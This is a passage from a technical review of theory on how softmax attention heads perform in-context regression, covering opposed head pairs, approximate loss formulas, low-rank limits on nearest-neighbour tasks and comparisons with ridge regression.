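The cancellation doesn't depend on the exponential. Suppose the weights are f(ωs_i)/Σ f(ωs_j) for some smooth f with f(0) = 1 and slope c at zero. Swapping γ for −γ still swaps the two heads, so the even-order terms still cancel, and the leading term is 2γcC. For the straight line f(u) = 1 + cu, the whole difference has a closed form:

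m(γ) − m(−γ) = 2γcC / (1 − c²γ²s̄²)

If the average score is zero, this is exactly the gradient step at any γ. On the four points, with c = 1 and γ = 0.1, the pair predicts 2.506.

He et al. trained two-head models with 1 + tanh(u), 1 + Cu and (1 + Cu)², for C equal to 0.5, 0.8 and 1, in the same setup as their softmax experiments. Every model learned an opposed pair of heads. The key-query weights ranged in magnitude from 0.127 to 0.368 and the output weights from 1.74 to 3.50, but the effective step size 2cγμ was between 0.88 and 1.01 in every model.

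However, the step sizes fall into two groups. They were about 0.88 for the exponential and the straight lines, and just over 1 for the tanh and squared functions. Much of this gap comes from measuring the slope only at zero. For Gaussian inputs and a long prompt, the pair's actual step is 2γμ times the ratio of the average of f′ to the average of f, both taken over the scores. This ratio is exactly c for the exponential and the straight line. For (1 + Cu)² it is c/(1 + C²γ²|x_q|²), which lowers the step sizes of the three squared models to about 0.92 at |x_q|² = 5.

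### Heads beyond the second

Suppose a model has eight heads, all with |ω| = γ. Every positive head computes the same average m(γ), and every negative head computes m(−γ). The prediction is then

ŷ = μ₊ m(γ) + μ₋ m(−γ)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the sums of the output weights in the two groups. This is a two-head model, whatever the number of heads and however they divide μ₊ between them. A group could even consist of a single head while the other has seven.

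A head with ω = 0 outputs the mean label, ȳ. If μ₊ and μ₋ don't sum to zero, this head can cancel the leftover multiple of ȳ. He and colleagues show that, under their approximate training loss, its best output weight is minus the sum of the other heads' output weights. If μ₊ and μ₋ do sum to zero, that weight is zero and the head contributes nothing.

A zero head can also replace the negative head. The combination (η/ω)(m(ω) − ȳ) has the gradient step as its leading term, but D no longer cancels, so the error shrinks only in proportion to ω. On the four points, D is zero because the inputs are symmetric about their mean, and this combination also gives 2.493.

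Heads with several different values of |ω| can do more:

- They can remove the γ² error. Take four-thirds of the prediction of a pair at γ and subtract one-third of the prediction of a pair at 2γ. The E terms cancel, and on the four points the pairs at 0.1 and 0.2 combine to give 2.4999.
- They can pick out curvature. Heads at γ, 0 and −γ with output weights in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1 cancel both ȳ and C and leave γ²D. That term measures whether labels are higher where the score is far from its average on either side, which a gradient step on a linear model cannot detect.

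One layer of these heads cannot carry out a second gradient step, however many heads it has. Each head's weights depend only on the inner products x_i·x_q between examples and query. A second step and ridge regression also require the inner products x_i·x_j between pairs of examples. The next section considers whether the opposed pair is the best use of the available heads for linear labels.

### Copying a layer of linear heads

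The same subtraction works for linear heads in general. A linear head with matrices A = KᵀQ and B = OV outputs (1/L) Σ B z_i (z_i·A z_q), where z_i is the whole column for example i. He and colleagues replace each such head with two softmax heads. One uses γA and B/(2γ), and the other uses −γA and −B/(2γ). For small γ, the 2H softmax heads together produce

(output of the H linear heads) − Σ_h B_h z̄ (z̄·A_h z_q)

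where z̄ is the average column. The correction term is the mean value times the mean score. It vanishes if the columns average to zero, and for the regression head it is just the debiasing, ȳ(x̄·x_q). On the four points at a query of 1, it equals 1 × 0.5, which is the difference between the plain gradient step's 3 and the debiased step's 2.5. In the prompts of He and colleagues, it is typically about 0.06.

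Because A can be any matrix, the construction also covers preconditioned gradient descent. For correlated inputs, He and colleagues describe trained pairs of heads whose key-query blocks are ±γΩ, where Ω is close to the inverse of the input covariance. Such a pair predicts with (x_i − x̄)·Ωx_q instead of (x_i − x̄)·x_q.

The softmax version has an advantage when the prompt length changes. A linear head needs the factor 1/L. If training at L = 40 builds 1/40 into its weights, a prompt of 80 examples doubles its step size. Softmax divides by a sum over the examples in the prompt, so its scaling adjusts to the prompt length. When He and colleagues trained on 40 examples and tested on 10 to 100, linear attention's error rose on prompts with more than 40 examples, while the softmax models' error kept falling.

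He and colleagues take this as evidence that softmax attention is more expressive. But the copy needs twice as many heads and reproduces the linear layer only up to the correction term.

### When each head sees only a few directions

So far every head has compared all d coordinates of an example with all d coordinates of the query. Heads in large transformers usually can't do this because their key and query matrices first project each vector down to r numbers, so the product KᵀQ has rank at most r. The usual rule is H = d/r, so adding heads makes each one narrower and keeps the number of parameters constant. The original transformer had width 512 and rank 64, and the language model LLaMA had width 8,192 and rank 128. The heads in the one-layer models of He and colleagues instead keep full rank however many there are.

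Narrow heads can still compute a gradient step together, because an inner product is a sum over coordinates. Suppose d = 2 and each head has rank 1. One head scores examples by ω times the product of the first coordinates and has output weight η/ω. The other scores them by −ω times the product of the second coordinates and has output weight −η/ω. The mean labels cancel, and the first-order terms add up to the debiased step over both coordinates. Because the heads use different coordinates, D no longer cancels, and the error shrinks in proportion to ω rather than ω². In general, d/r heads of rank r are enough, as long as there are at least two and their output weights sum to zero. The usual rule gives exactly d/r heads.

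Nearest-neighbour prediction doesn't split up in this way. The nearest example is the one with the largest total over all coordinates, and a head that sees only a few coordinates may rank the examples wrongly. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) prove in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (published as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*) that many narrow heads cannot easily make up for this.

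Their task is to return whichever of N points on the unit sphere lies closest to a query on the sphere. As the previous section showed, one full-rank head with a very large ω can do this, whatever N is. The lower bound already applies at N = 2, with two random points at right angles to each other and a random query. It is generous to the narrow heads:

- each head may choose its weights by any function at all of the full query and an r-dimensional projection of the points;
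- its output matrix may have full rank, so heads may be subtracted from one another.

Even so, the expected squared error stays above ε unless H is roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) or more. For comparison, always answering with the midpoint of the two points gives an error of 0.5.

The precise theorem has two parts. The first applies when the error is below a constant divided by d + 1 and r ≤ d − 3. The layer then needs more than a constant times 2^(d − (r+1) log₂(2d/r)) heads. With d = 64, the power of two is 2^50 for rank 1, 2^28 for rank 8 and 2^13 for rank 16. At rank 32 the exponent is −2, so the bound is trivial. The second part allows larger errors but requires d/r > 2e² ≈ 14.8. LLaMA's d/r of 64 meets this condition, but the original transformer's d/r of 8 does not.

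The proof reduces the task to predicting the sign of (x_1 − x_2)·x_q and expands this function in spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. No direction is special in the target function, so it spreads evenly over all the harmonics of a given degree. A head limited to r directions can match only a small fraction of them. It is unclear how tight the result is. For rank 1, the layer needs at least about d^(1/(4ε)) heads, while the best known construction uses about d^(2/ε²). At ε = 0.1, these are d^2.5 and d^200.

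Amsel and colleagues also study a variant that adds a fixed bias to each point's squared distance. With suitably scaled inputs, the error stays above 1/20 unless the number of heads times the size of their output matrices is exponential in d − r. This bound holds even when r is 99% of d, if d is large enough.

When there are two points, a random rank-1 head with a very large ω picks the right one slightly more than half the time, by a margin of order 1/√d. One attention layer can only add up such answers, which gives a blend of the two points. A second layer can count how many heads picked each point and return the one picked more often. This construction needs on the order of d³/ε² heads and a few extra input entries to store the count. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that for long lists of points, no low-rank transformer of fixed size works at any depth.

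The experiments used standard transformers trained on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to return the farthest point, because the nearest would be the point itself. With one layer, only full-rank heads learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. The theorem does not cover this case, so the practical limit seems stricter than the proven one. The full-rank heads learned key-query matrices close to a large negative multiple of the identity, which makes each of them a very sharp negative head. Low-rank heads did better with more layers but remained much less accurate than full-rank heads, and in two-layer models their accuracy fell as the number of points grew.

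Narrow heads also hurt performance outside nearest-neighbour tasks. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) reports that adding heads eventually hurts a transformer if each head shrinks to compensate. Performance improved steadily with more heads when the head size was held fixed. In a talk on their work, *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel and colleagues describe rerunning the code from an in-context regression study by Garg and colleagues with different numbers of heads. The models got worse as the rank fell from 48 to 3 at a constant parameter count.

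That last result is hard to explain. The labels in that study are linear, so the nearest-neighbour theorem doesn't apply, and narrow heads can represent one gradient step. The models have many layers and can compute more than one step, so the loss may come from what the later layers require, or narrow heads may be harder to train.

One full-rank head therefore outperforms many narrow ones when the answer depends on a single winner across all directions at once, but not when the answer is a sum over directions. A single head also cannot subtract the mean label, whatever its rank. *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention* proves that several softmax heads outperform one on in-context linear regression when the embedding dimension is large. Outside regression, Tesfaye and colleagues (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, found a similar need for a second head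 in problems on graphs. Gradient training reliably found one-head solutions for directed graphs without cycles and two-head solutions for graphs with cycles, where one-head models had difficulty reaching the optimum.

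## The best weights for linear targets

An opposed pair of heads can imitate a gradient step, but other weights for the same heads might predict better. To find the best weights, He and colleagues use an approximate formula for the expected squared error in terms of each head's ω and μ, which is simple enough to minimise by hand. For one head, the best weights give a wide, rescaled average of the labels. For two or more heads, they give the debiased gradient step, with less than half the excess error at d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1.

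### The approximate loss, term by term

Take standard Gaussian inputs and coefficients with variance 1/d, as in the main task, and let S₁ be the sum of μω over the heads. The expected squared error is then approximately

```
1 + σ² − 2 S₁ + S₁² + ((1 + σ²)/L) Σ_g Σ_h μ_g μ_h exp(d ω_g ω_h)
```

The 1 + σ² is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The two terms with S₁ follow from the earlier result that a head's weighted average of the inputs is close to ω x_q in a long prompt. (At finite length, its expected value is ω x_q (1 − E Σ p_i²), where the p_i are the softmax weights.) Together the heads therefore predict about S₁ β·x_q on average, which is correct when S₁ = 1.

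The double sum is the variance. Each label has variance 1 + σ², and two heads that put weight on the same examples share the errors from those labels. Their overlap is the sum, over all examples, of the product of the two heads' weights. In a long prompt it is close to exp(ω_g ω_h |x_q|²)/L, and He and colleagues replace |x_q|² with its mean, d. The overlap is more than 1/L for heads of the same sign and less for heads of opposite sign.

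Removing the σ² that no predictor can avoid leaves the excess error:

```
excess ≈ (1 − S₁)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) Σ_g Σ_h μ_g μ_h exp(d ω_g ω_h)
```

### One head, then a pair

With one head, S₁ is μω, and the excess error becomes

(1 − μω)² + a (μω)², where a = ((1 + σ²)/L) · exp(dω²)/ω²

For a given ω, the best product μω is 1/(1 + a), which leaves an excess error of a/(1 + a). All that remains is to make a small. The ratio exp(dω²)/ω² is lowest at ω² = 1/d, where it equals e·d. The best single head therefore has

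- ω = 1/√d
- μ = √d/(1 + a), with a = e(1 + σ²)d/L

Chen and colleagues had found these values earlier, as the point at which training a head on its own task settles.

The same steps work for a pair with key-query weights γ and −γ and output weights μ and −μ. Now S₁ is 2μγ, and the overlaps combine into a hyperbolic sine:

a = ((1 + σ²)/L) · sinh(dγ²)/γ²

Since sinh(x)/x equals 1 at zero and rises with x, the best γ is as close to zero as possible. In the limit, a is (1 + σ²)d/L, which is the one-head value divided by e. The output weight μ grows without bound, and the step size 2μγ tends to 1/(1 + a).

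For d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the formulas give:

| | Key-query weight | Output weight | a | S₁ | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.447 | 1.63 | 0.374 | 0.73 | 0.272 |
| Opposed pair | towards 0 | towards infinity | 0.138 | 0.88 | 0.121 |

Both models shrink their predictions (S₁ < 1) because accepting a little bias reduces variance, and the noisier single head shrinks more. To match the two-head model's error at 40 examples, one head would need e times as many, about 109.

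Readers who check this against the paper will hit two slips. Write T for the sum of the |μ_h|. For heads that share one size γ and have output weights summing to zero, the loss is

σ² + (1 − γT)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) sinh(dγ²) T²

He et al. print T instead of T² in the last term, though the optimal T they give next follows only from T². They also say that the loss at the optimal T increases with γ and then, a few lines later, that it decreases. Their proof in the appendix shows that it increases.

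The increase is very slight at first. At γ = 0.13, about the size reached in training, a is only 0.1% above its limit. Even a pair at ±1/√d, as far from zero as the best single head, would have an excess error of 0.139 by this formula. The formula therefore predicts that once γ is small, shrinking it further barely lowers the error.

### More heads do not help

The published optimality result, Theorem 4.2(ii), compares only models whose active heads share one value of |ω|. The approximate loss supports a stronger conclusion, which takes one more line of algebra. Let S_k be the sum of μ_h ω_h^k over the heads, so that S₀ is the sum of the output weights. Expanding the exponential gives

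```
excess ≈ (1 − S₁)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) [ S₀² + d S₁² + (d²/2) S₂² + (d³/6) S₃² + … ]
```

Every term in the bracket is a square, so none is negative. Dropping all of them except d S₁² leaves a lower bound that depends only on S₁, and its minimum is a/(1 + a), where a = (1 + σ²)d/L. Under this formula, no number of heads with any mixture of key-query weights can go below this value, and the opposed pair reaches it in the limit.

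The terms in the bracket correspond to those in the series for a head's output near ω = 0, with S₀ matching the mean label, S₁ the debiased gradient step and S₂ the curvature. On a linear target, only the gradient step carries information about β·x_q, so any part of the other terms that the heads don't cancel only adds variance.

### Where the factor e comes from

A single head cannot cancel any of the terms in the bracket. At ω = 1/√d and μ = √d, so S₁ = 1, these terms are d, d, d/2, d/6 and so on, which sum to e·d. The mean label contributes 37% of this variance, the gradient step another 37%, curvature 18% and higher-order terms the remaining 8%.

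We can also get this number from the weights. At ω = 1/√d, the scores ω x_i·x_q have a standard deviation of about 1 for a query of typical length. For Gaussian scores with that spread, the average of exp(2s) is e² and the square of the average of exp(s) is e, so Σ p_i² is about e/L. Equal weights on n examples would give 1/n, so the head's average is about as noisy as a plain average of L/e labels, or about 15 of the 40.

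The weighted mean input is ω x_q, so the prediction must be rescaled by μ = 1/ω to be right on average, which also multiplies the noise. Spreading the weights more evenly uses more examples but lowers ω, which requires a larger μ. The two effects balance at ω = 1/√d, which puts the mean input only 45% of the way to the query when d = 5.

The gap between one head and two is therefore due to variance, since both would be right on average with enough examples. The single head uses about 37% of the prompt, and this share does not fall as the prompt gets longer, so the head looks nothing like a nearest-neighbour method here.

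### How accurate the formula is

The informal statement of the approximation, Proposition 4.1, assumes d > log L, key-query weights of order at most √(log L/d) and output weights of order at most L^(1/5). Its error is then of order dH²L^(−1/5). The formal version in the appendix has an adjustable exponent λ and these conditions:

- every |ω| is at most 0.1·√(log L / max(d, log L));
- the larger of |μ| and μ² is at most of order L^(3/10 − λ/2) for every head.

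The error is then of order dH²L^(−λ).

We learn very little from these guarantees about the weights that the formula selects. With d = 5 and L = 40, the cap on |ω| is 0.086, below the trained values of 0.13 for the pair and 0.52 for one head. The one-head optimum of 1/√d would fit under the cap only if log L were at least 100, which requires prompts of more than 10^43 examples. The pair's optimum lies outside any cap on μ, because μ grows without limit. With λ = 1/5 and two heads, dH²L^(−λ) is 9.6, far larger than the loss it is supposed to approximate.

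The numerical evidence is much better than the theorem. He and colleagues compared the true and approximate losses of a two-head model at d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, and found close agreement when ω or μ is small. The limit of the pair also needs no approximation, since the error of a gradient step has an exact formula. For the plain step with the best step size, the appendix gives

excess = (d(1 + σ²) + 1) / (L + d(1 + σ²) + 1)

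which is 0.140 at these values. The same calculation for the debiased step gives this expression with L − 1 in place of L, so subtracting the mean input costs exactly one example. Its excess error is 0.143. The approximate loss, at 0.121, is about 15% too low.

### Exact risks for long prompts

For one head the approximation is rougher, and other work shows by how much. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, calculated the error to leading order in 1/L for noise-free labels. They assume infinitely many training prompts, hold the output weights fixed while finding the best key-query weights, and then adjust the output weights. For one head, the best key-query weight satisfies μω = 1 up to corrections that vanish as L grows, and the excess error is

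(1/L) [ μ² R^(d/2) + R^(d/2 + 1) ], where R = 1/(1 − 2ω²)

The factor R^(d/2) is the average of exp(ω²|x_q|²) over Gaussian queries. He et al. instead use exp(dω²), the exponential's value at a typical query length, which is always smaller than the average. A long query concentrates the softmax on fewer examples, and the extra error on long queries exceeds the reduction on short ones. At d = 5 and ω = 1/√d, the average is 3.59, compared with e ≈ 2.72. The approximate loss also has no counterpart to the R^(d/2 + 1) term.

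The average is finite only if ω² < 1/2. For d = 1 or 2, the supposed optimum ω = 1/√d violates this condition, so the simple formula applies only when d is reasonably large.

Cui and colleagues give a two-head example with output weights 2m and −m and key-query weights τ/m and (2τ − 1)/m, which keep S₁ at 1. Setting τ = 1 gives both heads the same key-query weight and reduces the model to a single head. They prove that τ = 1 is not the best choice, so a second head always helps. The example is still not the best possible pair, because its output weights sum to m instead of zero, which leaves some of the mean label in the prediction.

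Evaluated at d = 5 with noise-free labels, the long-prompt formulas give these values of excess error times L:

| Heads | Key-query weights | Excess error × L |
|---|---|---|
| One, at ω = 1/√d | 0.447 | 23.9 |
| One, best ω | 0.35 | 19.2 |
| Two, with output weights 2m and −m | about 0.27 and −0.33 | about 8 |
| Opposed pair | γ towards 0 | 6 |

Even with output weights in the ratio 2 to −1, the best key-query weights have opposite signs and similar sizes. Here the opposed pair outperforms the best single head by a factor of 3.2, which is more than e. This factor falls towards e as d grows and is about 2.7 at d = 100.

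Simulations by Cui and colleagues, with 200,000 repetitions per setting, agree well with their formulas at 1,000 examples. For a single head, the error is U-shaped in the output weight, and its minimum moves to larger weights as d increases. The approximate loss predicts the same shift, since its best μ is close to √d for long prompts.

### Is one head nonparametric?

He and colleagues call the single head a nonparametric predictor and the pair a parametric one, and write that an additional head "significantly improves the statistical rate". Nonparametric methods assume no formula for the target. Without one, their rate usually worsens as the dimension grows, because they must use smaller and smaller neighbourhoods.

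On these tasks, the single head's excess error is about e(1 + σ²)d/L in long prompts, so it falls in proportion to 1/L, just like the pair's. The published version of *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention*, by Cui and colleagues, also reports order 1/L for both, with a smaller constant for several heads. By the approximate loss, going from 40 to 400 examples cuts the single head's excess error from 0.27 to 0.036. This leaves 13% of the error, compared with the 42% given earlier for a local constant fit on a steep function.

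The head gets the faster rate because its best bandwidth doesn't depend on L. A local method narrows its window as data accumulate to remove bias. Here, rescaling by μ removes the bias instead, which works because the labels are linear and the inputs are Gaussian. The predictor is nonparametric in form, since it could be used on any target, but its error on linear targets doesn't behave like that of a nonparametric method. On these targets, the second head improves a constant but doesn't change the rate.

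### Noise, structure and nearby examples

Label noise has little effect on the best weights. In Cui and colleagues' formula, it multiplies the μ² term by 1 + σ² and leaves the other term unchanged, so the best output weight falls slightly as noise rises. At d = 5, the best μ² falls from 8.1 without noise to 7 when noise dominates. In the approximate loss, noise multiplies the whole variance by the same factor, so the best ω does not change.

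Correlated features and examples placed near the query are harder to summarise with one formula. Cui and colleagues still generally prefer several heads, and find that whether nearby examples help depends on their distance from the query. For example, suppose the inputs scatter around x_q with variance v in each coordinate. The mean label is then right on average, with an excess error of (v + σ²)/L. A single head with ω = 0 and μ = 1 computes this mean, which for small v is much more accurate than a gradient step on an ordinary prompt.

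This holds only for a model trained on such prompts. A pair trained on ordinary prompts multiplies the query by the covariance of inputs and labels, so its average prediction on the clustered prompt is about v times the true answer, before shrinkage. With v = 0.25, the prediction would be too small by a factor of four or more, even though every example is close to the query.

Extra heads can also reduce error by dividing up the labels. Chen and colleagues study prompts in which each label is a vector and each of its H entries depends on a separate block of coordinates. When the blocks are alike, the best single head has H times the error of a model with one head per block. This factor of H follows from the variance formula, which contains e·d for a head that predicts all the entries, because it has to compare all d coordinates, and e·d/H for a specialised head, which compares only d/H. The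 factor e remains because each specialised head is still a single softmax head.

### How close to Bayes-optimal

Ridge regression is the benchmark here, and He and colleagues describe the trained multi-head model as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor". Their Theorem 4.2(iii) takes d and L to infinity with d/L approaching a constant ξ. Provided that σ² + 1/ξ > 1, it bounds the ratio of the two total errors:

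(error of the gradient step)/(error of ridge) ≤ 1 + 1/(σ² (1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ))

At σ² = 0.1 and ξ = 1/8, the bound is 2.1. (The appendix gives a correction term twice as large, but its algebra supports the smaller one.) However, both errors include σ², which hides most of the difference between them. The same limit gives a formula for ridge regression's error, so we can compare the excess errors directly. The values below are for ξ = 1/8, and the one-head column uses the approximate loss.

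| σ² | One head, excess | Gradient step, excess | Ridge, excess | Ratio of total errors, step to ridge | Ratio of excess errors, step to ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.200 | 0.123 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.121 | 0.0141 | 1.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.256 | 0.112 | 0.0014 | 10.7 | 79 |
| 0 | 0.254 | 0.111 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |

At the noise level of the main experiments, the gradient step has nearly nine times the avoidable error of ridge regression in the limit. The gap remains at finite size. With exactly 5 dimensions and 40 examples, the debiased step has an excess error of 0.143, while ordinary least squares has σ²d/(L − d − 1), or 0.0147. Ridge regression does at least as well as least squares, so the ratio at this size is at least 9.7.

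As the noise disappears, 40 examples determine five coefficients exactly, and ridge regression recovers them. The gradient step doesn't improve in the same way, because most of its error comes from using a single number in place of the inverse of XᵀX. That substitution produces the 1 in (1 + σ²)d/L.

As prompts get longer, the ratio of total errors approaches 1 because σ² dominates both, but the ratio of excess errors grows toward (1 + σ²)/σ², which is 11 for σ² = 0.1. "Nearly optimal" is a fair description when labels are noisy or when σ² is part of the error that matters, but it overstates how well the model estimates β·x_q.

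### When the coefficients do not average zero

The results so far assume that β averages zero over the training tasks. If β instead varies around a fixed nonzero vector β₀, a model could in principle start from the guess β₀·x_q and use the examples only to correct it, but one attention layer of the kind studied here has trouble doing this.

Cui and colleagues prove that when the scatter of β around β₀ stays fixed as prompts get longer, the best single head makes almost no use of β₀. Its weight on the raw inputs goes to zero, and its excess error is the zero-mean error multiplied by the average of |β|². The same factor applies to their two-head example with no weight on the raw inputs. They find good solutions that rely on β₀ only if the variance of the scatter is of order 1/L.

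Storing β₀ in the raw-input weights does not help to leading order, because the query affects the layer's output only through the softmax weights. To compute β₀·x_q, the layer must reconstruct x_q from a weighted average of the example inputs, and that reconstruction is as noisy as the one it already uses for the labels.

Linear attention has the same difficulty, and adding heads does not fix it. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) study noise-free labels and coefficients with variance 1 around a non-zero mean. They prove that linear attention gains nothing from having more than d + 1 heads. Only one row of each head's output-value matrix matters, and that row has d + 1 entries. With d + 1 heads, each can handle one entry, and together they can compute anything that more heads could.

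In experiments with d = 10 dimensions and L = 10 examples, the loss fell as the number of heads rose to 11 and then levelled off. It stayed above the loss of a gradient step from β₀, and the gap grew in proportion to |β₀|². A gradient step from zero would also have a gap proportional to |β₀|². With the best step size, its error is (d + |β₀|²)(d + 1)/(L + d + 1), compared with d(d + 1)/(L + d + 1) for a step from β₀. The difference here is 0.52|β₀|². The extra heads can reduce this gap, but they did not close it.

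The placeholder 0 in the query's column acts as an initial guess. Xie and colleagues replaced it with w·x_q, where w is an extra trained vector. With this change, a single linear head matched the loss of the step from β₀. When the coefficients averaged zero instead, a non-zero guess made a multi-head model worse, in proportion to the squared size of the guess.

They also state a theorem that, for infinitely long prompts, no choice of weights makes the gradient of the loss vanish unless β₀ is zero. This cannot be right for the usual initial guess of zero. With identity covariance, a plain step with η = 1 converges to the true β·x_q whatever the mean of β, so its loss goes to zero, which is the minimum, and the gradient must vanish there. The experiments do show a gap, but it comes from the limited length of the prompts. The formula for a step from zero gives a gap of (d + 1)|β₀|²/(L + d +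 1), so with d = 10 it would shrink from 0.52|β₀|² at 10 examples to about 0.01|β₀|² at 1,000.

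## One head on curved targets and nearest-neighbour labels

On the linear tasks of the previous section, a single head could keep a wide window and correct the bias with its output weight μ. If the targets are curved or include an unknown constant, no single rescaling is right for every query, so the head can only become more accurate by narrowing its window. Collins and colleagues worked out how far it should narrow, and Li and colleagues studied the extreme case, where only the nearest example carries any information.

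### Bias, variance and the best window

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip, is the smallest number for which |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ Lip·|x − x'| for every pair of inputs x and x'. It measures the function's steepest slope.

When μ = 1 and the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, the head averages over a window of width about 1/√ω around the query. Labels in that window differ from f(x_q) by at most about Lip/√ω, so the squared bias is at most of order Lip²/ω. The sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the window holds about L·ω^(−(d−1)/2) examples, and averaging over them leaves a noise variance of about σ²ω^((d−1)/2)/L. A larger ω reduces the bias but increases the variance.

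The best ω depends only on the ratio Λ = L·Lip²/σ². Multiplying every label by ten also multiplies Lip and σ by ten, so Λ and the best ω stay the same.

Many functions have less bias than the worst case. For an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), the differences between the labels and the query's true value nearly cancel across opposite sides of the query. A small bias remains because the sphere curves away from the query, so the average input lies about (d − 1)/(2ω) inside it. The squared bias is of order Lip²/ω².

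Collins and colleagues analysed two classes of functions:

- affine: f(x) = l w·x + b
- ReLU: f(x) = l₁ max(w·x, 0) + l₂ max(−w·x, 0) + b

Here w is a random direction, and the other numbers are uniform between −Lip and Lip. The ReLU functions have one slope on each side of a kink. Theorem 3.4 states that the best key-query matrix is ω times the identity for evenly spread inputs. If the inputs come from a stretched sphere, the best matrix also undoes the stretch. The theorem bounds ω between two powers of Λ, up to constants that depend on d:

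| Functions | Lowest power of Λ | Highest power of Λ | From balancing bias and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1/(d+4) | 2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4)) | 2/(d+3) |
| ReLU | 1/(d+2) | 2/(d+2) | 2/(d+2) |

The last column is a rough calculation rather than part of the theorem. For the ReLU functions, it assumes that the kink affects only queries within a window's width of it, which makes the average squared bias of order Lip²/ω^(3/2). It also counts d − 1 dimensions for the surface of the sphere, where the proof uses d. (The appendix gives a slightly higher upper power for affine functions, with d in place of d + 1 in the denominator.)

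In five dimensions, the balanced power for affine functions is 1/4, so ten times as many examples would raise ω by a factor of 1.8 and narrow the window by a quarter.

### Trained heads and transfer between functions

To test the theorem, Collins and colleagues trained heads with d = 5, Lip = 1, σ = 0.01 and L = 20, varying Lip, σ or L one at a time. They used the ReLU functions and cosines cos(Lip·w·x), with ten runs per setting. The norm of the key-query matrix rose with Lip for both function classes, on both an even and an uneven distribution over the sphere. During training, the norm grew more slowly with more noise and faster with more examples, which is consistent with the theorem.

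These runs are far outside the proof's conditions. For ReLU functions, the appendix requires L to be at least of order (Lip·log L/σ)^d, which is above 10¹² at these settings. The experiments therefore support the direction of each effect but not the exponents. They also can't produce a negative head, because Collins and colleagues used the same matrix for keys and queries.

Theorem 3.5 covers heads that meet new functions after training on ReLU functions. If the new function has the same Lip, the error is at most of order Lip²·Λ^(−1/(d+2)), whatever its shape. If the new functions are ReLU functions with another constant Lip', the window has the wrong width:

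- for steeper functions, the window is too wide, and the error grows in proportion to Lip'²;
- for flatter functions, the window is too narrow, so the head averages away less noise than it could, however flat the function is.

Collins and colleagues conclude that a head can learn new tasks in context "if and only if" their Lip is similar to that seen in training. That is too strong, because both lower bounds on the error for mismatched tasks still fall to zero as prompts get longer. A mismatch makes the head need more examples but doesn't necessarily stop it from learning.

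The transfer experiments used 200 examples. Heads trained on affine, ReLU or cosine functions with Lip = 1 did about equally well on all three classes. On cosines with Lip = 1, heads trained on cosines with Lip = 0.1 or Lip = 10 did much worse. (The paper's text and caption disagree on whether the well-matched head in that last comparison had trained on affine functions or cosines, but the first experiment covers both.)

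The transfer from affine functions to cosines is a fairly weak test because the cosine labels vary little. On the unit sphere with d = 5, cos(w·x) stays between 0.54 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Always predicting the mean label would give a squared error of about 0.01, so a head could do well with almost any reasonably wide window.

### Ignoring directions that do not matter

A function may be steep in some directions and flat in others. Collins and colleagues model this with linear functions that depend only on the part of x in a k-dimensional subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix B. x also varies along the remaining d − k directions, but this has no effect on the labels.

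If the head counts similarity in those directions, it boosts the weights of some examples for reasons unrelated to their labels, which adds variance without reducing bias. By Theorem 4.4, the best key-query matrix is cBBᵀ for some positive c, so the head compares inputs only within the subspace. The proof shows that reducing the largest boost always lowers the loss, until all examples have the same boost.

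The theorem requires either noise-free labels or exactly two examples, and it covers only symmetric matrices with a cap on their size in the relevant directions. Under that cap, the part of the score that matters lies between −1 and 1, so the most similar example gets at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the least similar. The theorem therefore does not cover very narrow windows. The appendix doubles the cap for noise-free labels.

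In experiments with d = 10, k = 2 and L = 50, softmax heads recovered the subspace for affine, quadratic and cosine functions, and their test error fell as they did. Linear attention learned no meaningful structure for any of the three function classes.

### What linear attention cannot represent

Collins and colleagues present the failure of linear attention as evidence that the softmax is necessary. They state in Theorem 3.6 that linear attention has an error of at least order Lip² on ReLU functions, however many examples it is given. The proof gives the bound as Lip²/3, which equals the variance of the random offset b.

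A linear-attention head predicts a linear function of the query, so its prediction changes sign when the query does. It can't represent a constant or any other even function, meaning one with f(−x) = f(x). The ReLU target splits into three parts:

f(x) = b + ((l₁ − l₂)/2) w·x + ((l₁ + l₂)/2) |w·x|

Linear attention can fit only the middle part. For d = 5, the mean squares of the three parts are 0.333, 0.033 and 0.033, in units of Lip². Linear attention's error is therefore at least 0.367, compared with 0.4 for always predicting zero.

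Most of this failure disappears if the model can also output the mean label. Suppose it subtracts the mean from the labels, takes a gradient step and adds the mean back. In a long prompt, the only remaining error is then 0.0099, from the variation of |w·x| around its average. Offsets and other constant terms account for 97% of the lower limit, and curvature accounts for the other 3%.

The subspace experiments have the same problem. The quadratic and cosine functions are even, so on average the examples give a linear head no signal. The affine functions contain a fixed offset of 2, whose square is about 40 times the mean square of the varying part. These comparisons show that linear attention lacks a constant term and cannot fit even functions, but not how much an adjustable window adds once a model has a constant term.

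With 200 noise-free examples from the ReLU class, a rough calculation gives an error of 0.011 for the mean label plus a gradient step, and 0.004 for a single softmax head with ω near 12. With 20 examples, both errors are just under 0.02. Local averaging is more accurate on this curved class, but only when the examples are dense enough for a narrow window to contain several.

### Copying the nearest label

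Li and colleagues removed the smooth function altogether. They spread inputs evenly over the unit sphere and gave each one a label of +1 or −1, independent of its position. The correct answer for a query is the label of its nearest example. Because the labels are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of a head with weights p_i is

E[(1 − p_*)² + Σ p_i²]

where p_* is the weight on the nearest example and the sum covers the others. Any weight on the other examples adds only noise, so the best window contains a single example.

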